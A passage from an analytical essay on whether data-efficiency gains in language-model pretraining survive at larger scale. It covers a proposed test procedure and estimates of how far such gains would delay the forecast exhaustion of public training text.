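A gain over a well-tuned baseline can still shrink as models grow. Wen and colleagues tuned AdamW and ten other optimizers separately, then calculated how many times as many tokens AdamW would need to match each one's loss. Because no text was repeated, this ratio measures data efficiency at a fixed model size. For the best optimizers, which adjust whole matrices of weights together, the ratio was about 1.4 at 0.1 billion parameters but only 1.1 at 1.2 billion. A curve fitted to 16 runs predicts that Muon, one of the best at small scale, would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion.

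Other researchers dispute this decline. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) reports a steady speedup of about 1.4 times from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, provided that weight decay falls in inverse proportion to the model's width and the learning rate scales by a similar rule. Wen and colleagues changed only Muon's learning rate as models grew, because their small-scale tests suggested its other settings could stay the same. The fading gain may therefore partly reflect poor settings for the larger models. A decline in a multiplier is convincing only if the researchers retuned the new method at the larger scale.

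Longer training can also reverse a ranking. Kaddour and colleagues tested layer stacking, which trains a shallow model and then copies its layers to make a deeper one. On a test of following instructions, the stacked T5 model scored 38.9 after six hours, and the baseline scored 34.2. After 24 hours, the stacked model still scored 38.9, but the baseline had reached 39.5. With another model, BERT, layer stacking instead went from slightly behind the baseline to slightly ahead on the GLUE language tests, though its final lead was no larger than the variation between baseline runs.

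### Methods that need a large model and little text

Some regularization methods help mainly when a model is large relative to its training set. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, for example, the benefit of masking grew about fivefold as models went from 0.7 to 14 parameters per unique token. The best ensemble that Kim and colleagues trained used members with 7 parameters per token.

The run that exhausts public text would probably have a much lower ratio of parameters to unique tokens. It is forecast to use about $5 \times 10^{28}$ operations. With four epochs on 100 trillion unique tokens, that would allow about 21 trillion parameters, or 0.2 per unique token. Tests with several parameters per unique token could therefore overstate the gain, even if the gain did not depend on the amount of text.

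The best settings change with scale too. Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, searched for the best settings at 110 combinations of model size, epochs and text, using 25 million to 400 million unique tokens. They fitted the best weight decay as

$$\lambda^{*} = 108\,U^{-0.870}\,N^{0.398}\,R^{0.660}$$

where $U$ is the number of unique tokens, $N$ the number of parameters and $R$ the number of epochs. If text and model size both grow tenfold, the best weight decay falls to about a third of its previous value.

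Under this rule, the best weight decay should fall by more than 60% over the eightfold range Kim and colleagues tested, but they found that it stayed near 0.8. The two groups used different optimizers, so the rule may not apply to Kim and colleagues' models. Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, used the same optimizer as Kim and colleagues and found that a weight decay of 0.3 was best for a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 1 billion tokens. Kim and colleagues needed 3.2 for a similar model trained on 200 million. If the best value keeps falling towards the usual 0.1 as the amount of data grows, strong weight decay will add little to the largest runs.

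A good method can look worse than it is if its small-scale settings are kept at large scale. Baron and colleagues reproduced an earlier recipe that used the same settings at every scale. On 100 million tokens, its predicted loss fell to 3.35 at $10^{19}$ operations and then rose with more compute. The original experiments had stopped before that point. With settings that changed with scale, and with ensembles, the loss was 3.27 at $10^{19}$ operations and below 3.20 at $10^{20}$.

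### Costs and failures that appear only in large runs

Each training step must finish before the next can start, so a method that needs many small steps may take too long however many processors are available. Min trained on 333 million to 3 billion unique tokens and found that small batches work better when text is repeated. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1 billion tokens, reducing the batch from 512 passages to 64 lowered the best loss from 3.124 to 2.977. Given Kim and colleagues' loss floor and exponent, this reduction in loss is roughly equivalent to having 1.7 times as much text.

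At the smaller batch size of about 262,000 tokens, one pass over 10 trillion tokens would take 38 million steps, or more than a year at one second per step. Min estimates by extrapolation that a 70-billion-parameter model with that much unique text could need over 20 years to approach its best result. A developer with a deadline would have to use larger batches and give up part of the gain. Ensembles avoid this delay because their members can train at the same time, but the compute they need still grows enormously.

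Training can also become unstable at larger scale, even with a change that helped at a smaller one. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, tested 19 newer changes to the Transformer. Only two gave a statistically significant improvement at 1.2 billion parameters after correction for the number of tests. One was HybridNorm, which changes where the network rescales its internal signals. At 3 billion parameters, all three HybridNorm runs broke down between steps 2,800 and 3,500. The 1.2-billion-parameter runs had shown no sign of instability, though different settings might have prevented the failures at 3 billion.

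### When small tests understate a gain

A small test can also miss most of a gain. The advantage of Transformers over LSTMs, for example, grows with compute. Wen and colleagues found that, for a given model size, the best optimizers' advantage over AdamW grew with the amount of training text.

Zhao and colleagues tested seven changes that raised average benchmark accuracy by about 0.5 points at 1.2 billion parameters and by about 1.2 points at 3 billion. They trained the larger baseline only once, so an unusually low score on that run would have inflated all seven gains. To explain the whole increase, the score would have to be about 0.7 points too low, or three times the standard deviation between baseline runs at the smaller size. Some of the increase is therefore probably real, although scores could vary more between runs at 3 billion parameters.

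Gains that grow with scale are no easier to extrapolate than gains that shrink, because the way a gain depends on scale may change at larger scales. Epoch AI's essay on software progress makes this point about the LSTM results.

### A test procedure

1. **Tune both methods equally.** Wen and colleagues changed one setting at a time, kept a change if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated the process until nothing helped. For one small AdamW model, changing just the batch size and the length of the learning-rate warm-up lowered the loss by 0.035. This is more than masking achieved in Xu and colleagues' largest models.

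2. **Use at least four scales, with the same shape of run.** A suitable series would be 100 million, 1 billion, 10 billion and 100 billion unique tokens, with 0.2 parameters per token and four epochs. The largest model would have 20 billion parameters and need about $5 \times 10^{22}$ operations per run, a millionth of the compute in the forecast's exhaustion run. Both methods need retuning at every scale, or settings from a rule that has passed a test at larger scales.

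3. **Fit the multiplier against scale.** A simple formula is
$$m(U) = m_0\,(1-f)^{\log_{10}(U/U_0)}$$
where $m_0$ is the multiplier at the smallest scale $U_0$, and $f$ is the fraction lost with each tenfold increase in text. A negative $f$ means that the gain grows.

4. **Hold out the largest run.** The researchers should fit the formula to the smaller runs and publish its prediction before training the largest. Baron and colleagues did something similar for their settings. They refitted their rules using only runs with at most a sixteenth of the target run's compute, and the rules still predicted nearly the best settings.

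5. **Report the uncertainty.** This requires several runs of both methods, including any that failed. Zhao and colleagues advise treating a gain of less than about 0.5 points on their benchmarks as noise. With 19 tests at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is about 62%.

Narang and colleagues recommend keeping settings fixed as far as possible, because a useful change should work without much tuning. Fixed settings are a good test of how easily other people can use a method. A comparison with tuned settings is more relevant for forecasting whether a gain will hold at large scale, because a developer will carefully tune a very expensive run.

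### An invented example

Suppose a new method has a multiplier of 2 at 100 million unique tokens. The table shows what happens if the multiplier falls by 5%, 10% or 15% with each tenfold increase in text. All the numbers are invented.

| Unique tokens | Falls by 5% | Falls by 10% | Falls by 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 billion | 1.90 | 1.80 | 1.70 |
| 10 billion | 1.81 | 1.62 | 1.45 |
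| 100 billion | 1.71 | 1.46 | 1.23 |
| 1 trillion | 1.63 | 1.31 | 1.04 |
| 10 trillion | 1.55 | 1.18 | 0.89 |
| 100 trillion | 1.47 | 1.06 | 0.75 |

At 1 billion tokens, the multipliers in the three cases differ by only 0.2. At 100 trillion, the method is worth almost 50% more text in one case, almost nothing in another, and is worse than the baseline in the third. Wen and colleagues measured a steeper decline than any of these, about a fifth for a tenfold increase in model size. At that rate, a multiplier of 2 would fall to about 1, which is no gain, after about three tenfold increases.

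Now suppose the true fall is 10% and each measured multiplier has a standard error of 5%. Fitting the first three scales gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.75 to 1.51 for the multiplier at 100 trillion tokens. Adding the 100-billion-token scale narrows the interval to about 0.87 to 1.30, which still includes both a useful gain and a loss.

These intervals assume that the formula is right. Another reasonable formula has the multiplier's excess over 1 fall by a fifth each time, so the multiplier goes from 2.00 to 1.80 and then to 1.64. At 100 billion tokens, this formula gives 1.51 instead of 1.46. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, those differ by only about 0.003 in loss, so even a carefully tuned experiment might not tell them apart. At 100 trillion tokens, the alternative formula gives 1.26 instead of 1.06.

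### Evidence above 10 billion unique tokens

Several studies have used more than 10 billion unique tokens, but they mostly test repetition or methods with modest gains.

| Method | Unique tokens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Four epochs (Muennighoff and colleagues) | 44 billion | Loss 0.5% higher than with four times as much fresh text |
| Ten epochs with twice the usual weight decay (Fang and colleagues) | About 25 billion | Better than ten epochs with the usual setting, worse than fresh text of the same quality |
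| Diffusion on general text (Ni and colleagues) | Up to 96 billion | Overtook next-token prediction only with 1.5 billion or fewer |
| Rewriting by a model trained on the same text (*Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*) | 50 billion | Multiplier of about 1.2 |

The rewriting result is the most worrying for forecasts, because the same method's estimated multiplier was about 2 at 10 billion tokens.

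Experiments with much stronger weight decay come close to this range. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) compares weight decay of 0.1 and 1.0 on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens, with up to 16 epochs and models of up to 1 billion parameters. It uses the same learning rate and batch size for both, which isolates the effect of weight decay but may leave either setting performing below its best.

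Other recent experiments are much smaller. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses 75 million tokens and leaves larger scales to future work. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026), which studies overfitting and ensembles, varies the training set from 10 million to 100 million tokens. It uses one run per strategy at each size.

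No known public test of ensembles, or of weight decay at ten times the usual strength, uses more than 10 billion unique tokens. There also appears to be no public account from a large developer of training a frontier model with too little text. Such results may exist in technical reports or inside the companies, but for now the multiplier of 5 has no known public test within a factor of 1,000 of the size of a frontier training set.

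## Turning a gain into a later exhaustion date

Even if a gain holds at frontier scale, it delays exhaustion only in proportion to the logarithm of the gain. The length of the delay also depends on how fast the supply of text and the demand for it are growing.

### The 2024 forecast

Villalobos and colleagues based their estimate of the supply on the size of Google's index, about 250 billion pages (95% interval 100 billion to 1.2 trillion). An average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, or 1,750 tokens at 4 bytes each. Allowing for the uncertainty in each number, they put the raw text of the indexed web at 510 trillion tokens (130 trillion to 2,100 trillion). After adjusting for quality and repetition, they estimated an effective stock of about 400 trillion. Their summary of the work gives 300 trillion instead (90% interval 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion).

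They assume that the stock grows by 0% to 10% a year, a wide range because the evidence conflicts. Google's index has stayed about the same size for a decade, while the text on an average page has grown by 2% to 4% a year. But between 2% and 16% of links stop working each year, so many new pages must be replacing the lost ones.

To project demand, they fitted a trend to about 80 language models from 2010 to 2024. Training sets grew by 0.38 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year, or 2.4 times, with a 95% interval of 0.27 to 0.48 OOM. The largest sets at the time typically held around 10 trillion tokens, and Llama 3's had 15 trillion. The researchers also projected demand from the growth of training compute, assuming 20 tokens per parameter. The two projections agree closely until about 2030, when limits on electricity, chips and money begin to slow the compute-based one. The forecast gives the two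 projections equal weight.

The median exhaustion date is 2028, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032. A single division comes close to the median:

$$\frac{\log_{10}(400/15)}{0.38} \approx 3.8 \text{ years}$$

Counting from Llama 3's release in April 2024, that is the beginning of 2028.

### What has changed since 2024

Villalobos and colleagues don't appear to have revised the forecast. The 2026 edition of the AI Index, an annual report on the field, still cites a range of 2026 to 2032, according to Data Stewards' *AI summer data winter*.

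Training sets grew as expected for a year. Epoch AI lists 36 trillion tokens for Alibaba's Qwen3, released in April 2025, 2.4 times Llama 3's total from a year earlier. Repeating the division with 36 trillion gives early 2028 again.

Growth in the published figures then stalled. DeepSeek trained its largest 2026 model, V4-Pro, on 33 trillion tokens, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Recode China AI's *DeepSeek Didn't Show Up* reports that the training data for Z.ai's GLM-5 grew from 23 trillion to 28.5 trillion tokens. If the largest training set still held 36 trillion tokens in mid-2026, growth since Llama 3 has averaged only about 1.5 times a year. Even if growth then returned to 2.4 times a year, exhaustion would come in early 2029.

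These figures may miss the largest runs, because several leading developers don't publish the size of their training sets. Compute gives another estimate. Epoch AI finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year (4 to 6 times) since 2020, and that the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations. The forecast's exhaustion run needs 100 times as much. At fivefold annual growth, training compute would reach that level in mid-2028, 2.9 years after Grok 4's release in July 2025.

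Two figures from Epoch AI imply an earlier date, but neither is convincing. The first is its current estimate that language datasets grow by a factor of 3.7 a year. At that rate, datasets would have grown from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens to 56 trillion by April 2025 and 205 trillion by April 2026, far more than most developers have reported. The second is the 150 trillion tokens that Epoch AI lists, without explanation, for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. It lists only 23 trillion for a smaller model that OpenAI released on the same day. If the 150 trillion were all unique human text, exhaustion would be due about now, but the figure may include repeated or generated text.

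Differences between tokenizers matter less. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model trained on 12.5 trillion tokens. The same text would be more than 15 trillion tokens with any of the other tokenizers in its comparison. A difference of a fifth shifts the exhaustion date by two or three months.

A change in model design could matter more. V4-Pro is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token, so its training took roughly $10^{25}$ operations. For that much compute, the forecast's formula gives about 5.7 trillion tokens, but DeepSeek used nearly six times as many. If the largest runs had the same proportions, they would exhaust the stock about two years earlier than the compute projection implies.

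A median of 2028 or early 2029 still seems reasonable, and 2.4 times a year remains a fair central rate for demand.

### From a multiplier to a delay

Let $S_0$ be today's effective stock and $D_0$ the size of today's largest training set. If demand grows by $g$ OOM a year and the stock by $s$, the two are equal after $t$ years, where

$$D_0 \times 10^{gt} = S_0 \times 10^{st} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad t = \frac{\log_{10}(S_0/D_0)}{g - s}$$

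A method with a data-efficiency multiplier of $m$ makes the stock go $m$ times as far. Replacing $S_0$ with $mS_0$ and subtracting the original date leaves

$$\text{delay} = \frac{\log_{10} m}{g - s}$$

The size of the stock cancels out, so a forecaster can calculate the delay without knowing how much text exists. The table applies the formula to four multipliers from earlier sections, before any discounts.

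| Multiplier | Demand grows 2.4 times a year, fixed stock | Same demand, stock grows 5% a year | Demand grows 3.7 times a year, fixed stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 (masking) | 0.3 years | 0.3 years | 0.2 years |
| 2.29 (strong weight decay, fitted limit) | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 5.17 (weight decay and ensembles, fitted limit) | 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 12.9 (q0, before removing repetition) | 2.9 | 3.1 | 2.0 |

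Each doubling of the multiplier delays exhaustion by about nine and a half months at the central rate, whether it goes from 1 to 2 or from 10 to 20. Across the forecast's ranges for both growth rates, a multiplier of 5.17 delays it by between 1.5 and 3.1 years.

The delay is smaller than the uncertainty about the stock. The interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens is a tenfold range, equal to 2.6 years at the central rate, and a multiplier of 5.17 would delay exhaustion by less than that.

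Still, replacing even a modest gain with new writing would be very expensive. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. That is about 88 trillion tokens, which would nearly double the 100 trillion or so unique tokens in the effective stock. A multiplier of 1.9 would have the same effect, delaying exhaustion by about nine months.

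### Checking the rule against published results

The formula also works for changes that increase demand. Villalobos and colleagues found that exhaustion would come one year earlier if developers "overtrained" their models by a factor of 5, meaning that they used five times as many tokens per parameter as is compute-optimal.

At the same compute, that takes only 2.2 times as much text, so the formula gives 0.92 years, close to their result. Using the full factor of 5 would give 1.8 years. Overtraining by a factor of 100 takes ten times as much text, so the formula puts the date 2.6 years earlier, at about 2025 instead of 2028, which also matches their projection.

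Estimates of private text allow a looser check of the formula. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion tokens (1,000 trillion). Adding a high estimate for the indexed web, also about a quadrillion, brings the total to 3 quadrillion, which they say would delay exhaustion by about a year and a half. The formula gives a delay of 1.3 years if the stock triples from 1 quadrillion, and 2.0 years if it grows almost sixfold from their median estimate of 510 trillion for the indexed web. The published figure lies between the two, so the formula is about right, but its result depends on the starting stock.

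The researchers' revised forecast also fits. In 2022 they expected developers to use up the stock of high-quality text, about 10 trillion tokens, by 2024. Raising the stock to 400 trillion should have delayed that date by 4.2 years, and the new median date was four years later. They changed their methods between the two forecasts, so the close agreement is partly luck.

The formula assumes constant growth rates. If a large gain pushed exhaustion well past 2030, when projected compute growth slows, the delay would be longer than the formula predicts.

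### How fast data efficiency would have to improve

A single gain postpones exhaustion once. If data efficiency instead improves by $h$ OOM every year, the demand for unique text grows by only $g - h$, and exhaustion comes after

$$t = \frac{\log_{10}(S_0/D_0)}{g - s - h}$$

The stock never runs out if $h$ is at least $g - s$. With a fixed stock, this break-even rate is 0.38 OOM a year, or a factor of 2.4 a year. If the stock grows 5% a year, the rate falls to a factor of about 2.3. Across the forecast's ranges, it lies between factors of 1.7 and 3.0 a year.

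The table starts with 36 trillion tokens in the largest training set, a fixed stock of 400 trillion, and demand that would otherwise grow by a factor of 2.4 each year.

| Yearly improvement in data efficiency | OOM a year | Years until exhaustion | Delay in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.8 | – |
| 1.26 times | 0.10 | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| 1.58 times | 0.20 | 5.8 | 3.1 |
| 2.0 times | 0.30 | 13.1 | 10.3 |
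| 2.4 times | 0.38 | Never | Unlimited |

The delay is short until the improvement approaches the break-even rate, and then the delay grows very quickly. But to stay at that rate, data efficiency would have to increase by a factor of 80 in five years and about 6,300 in ten. The largest multiplier for general web text in the experiments described earlier is 12.9, measured against a weak baseline.

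Villalobos and colleagues suggest that data efficiency might already be improving fast enough, based on an estimate that compute requirements fall by 0.4 OOM a year (0.1 to 0.8). Data efficiency would have to account for at least nine tenths of that progress at the central estimate, or half of it at the top of the interval. But studies of improvements in method suggest a ceiling of roughly 0.02 to 0.11 OOM a year on gains in data efficiency. By the formula, a steady gain in that range would delay exhaustion by between two months and just over a year. The suggestion could still be right, but only if data efficiency is improving much faster than those studies found.

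Even this calculation is probably too generous, because developers were already improving their methods during the years when training sets grew 2.4 times a year. Subtracting the same progress from that trend would count it twice. Growth would slow only if methods improved faster than they did in those years, or if developers began to use their gains to save text instead of to train better models.

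The requirement is also stricter if progress is to continue at its old pace. If data efficiency has been improving by 0.1 OOM a year while datasets grew by 0.38 OOM, effective data has been growing by 0.48 OOM a year. Once the supply of unique text stops growing, data efficiency alone would have to improve by 0.48 OOM, or a factor of three, every year.

Developers show little sign of economizing on data yet. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens from a corpus of "more than 32T", so training probably used most of the text only about once. DeepSeek also used the conventional weight decay of 0.1.

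### When developers keep spending the same compute

The delay formula assumes that developers use a gain to reach the same loss with less text. If they keep their compute budget and train a better model instead, the demand for text falls only by about the square root of the multiplier, as the earlier comparison with compute efficiency showed. The delay is then about half as long:

$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{0.51\,\log_{10} m}{g - s}$$

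The forecast's exhaustion run uses $5 \times 10^{28}$ operations, 400 trillion effective tokens and about 20 trillion parameters. A method with a multiplier of 4 could reach the same loss with the same number of parameters, 100 trillion effective tokens and a quarter of the compute. Demand would then take 1.6 years to grow back to 400 trillion tokens. But a developer who used the full compute budget would train a model with about 41 trillion parameters on 197 trillion tokens. That model would be better, but demand would return to 400 trillion tokens after 0.8 years.

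Since developers usually spend the whole budget, the shorter delay is the better prediction while fresh text remains. The longer delay shows how long developers could keep up with the old trend in loss before a shortage of text limited them.

Halving would be wrong for a method that saves text by using much more compute, because the developer has no savings to spend. What matters then is whether the compute will be available in time. Suppose a method uses $k$ times the baseline's compute on the same text. By the end of the full delay, the old approach would have been using $m$ times as much text and $m^2$ times as much compute. The developer can therefore afford the method by that date only if

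$$k \le m^2$$

Kim and colleagues' largest single model with strong weight decay narrowly fails. Its multiplier of 2.09 allows 4.4 times the baseline's compute, but it uses 4.7 times. Their ensemble of five models has a multiplier of 3.75, which allows 14 times the baseline's compute, but it uses 47 times. If compute grows fivefold a year, the extra compute for the ensemble would arrive about nine months too late.

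### A worked estimate

Multiplying the q0 multiplier of 12.9 by 1.3 for masking and by 1.2 for rewriting with a model trained on the same text would give about 20, which would delay exhaustion by 3.4 years. The table applies the discounts one at a time. The discount for repetition comes from measurements, while the others require assumptions.

| Multiplier remaining | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
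| Product of the separate claims | 20.1 | 20.1 | 20.1 |
| After removing repetition and the weak baseline | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| After loss at scale | 1.9 | 2.7 | 5.0 |
| After overlap between methods | 1.3 | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| After the compute limit | 1.0 | 1.5 | 4.3 |
| Delay in years | 0 | 0.5 | 1.7 |

Ordinary four-epoch training of q0's model accounts for a factor of 4.0 in its gain. The effective stock already assumes about that much repetition, so dividing by 4.0 avoids counting it twice and leaves 3.2 for q0 and 5.0 for the combination. The gains from masking and rewriting don't need this correction because their baselines already repeated the text. A gain of 3.2 is also plausible because Kim and colleagues' five-model ensemble has a multiplier of 3.75 over a baseline that repeats its text.

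The next discount is for scale. The exhaustion run would have about 100 trillion unique tokens, a million times as many as the q0 experiments used. The low case assumes that the combined multiplier shrinks by 15% with each tenfold increase in text, and the middle case assumes 10%. The high case assumes no loss, which would fit Kim and colleagues' results, but their experiments cover less than a tenfold increase.

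Gains measured separately also tend to overlap. Gundlach and colleagues compared separate and combined compute savings twice, and found that 67% of the expected gain, measured in orders of magnitude, remained in one comparison and 23% in the other. The high and low cases apply these shares to masking and rewriting, and the middle case uses 45%. The q0 multiplier needs no reduction for overlap because Mandal and colleagues measured the whole recipe at once.

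The last discount is for compute. In the low case, with a multiplier of 1.3, the developer can justify less than twice the baseline's compute. Masking alone roughly doubles compute, and ensembles take far more, so the developer gains nothing. In the middle case, the developer can justify about 4.4 times the baseline's compute, which is nearly enough for strong weight decay on a larger model. That method gave Kim and colleagues 56% of their five-model ensemble's gain in OOM, so the middle case keeps that share. The high case keeps the whole gain, but it requires a multiplier of 4.3 for at most 19 times the baseline's compute, which nobody has shown a method can achieve.

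Even the middle case is somewhat optimistic about compute, because it assumes that a model much smaller relative to its text than Kim and colleagues' largest single model would gain about as much. With 100 trillion unique tokens, a model with the same proportions as theirs would take about 67 times the compute of the exhaustion run.

The assumption that the multiplier shrinks at scale is the most useful one to test. If the multiplier didn't shrink at all, the delay in the middle case would rise from about half a year to 0.9 years.

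Growth in demand affects the result at least as much. If training sets grow by a factor of 3.7 a year, the delay falls to about four months in the middle case and 1.1 years in the high case. If they keep growing by a factor of only 1.5 a year, as the published figures since Llama 3 suggest, the original delays roughly double, to 1.0 and 3.7 years. At that slower rate, a training set of 36 trillion tokens in mid-2026 wouldn't reach 400 trillion until 2032, even with no improvement in data efficiency.
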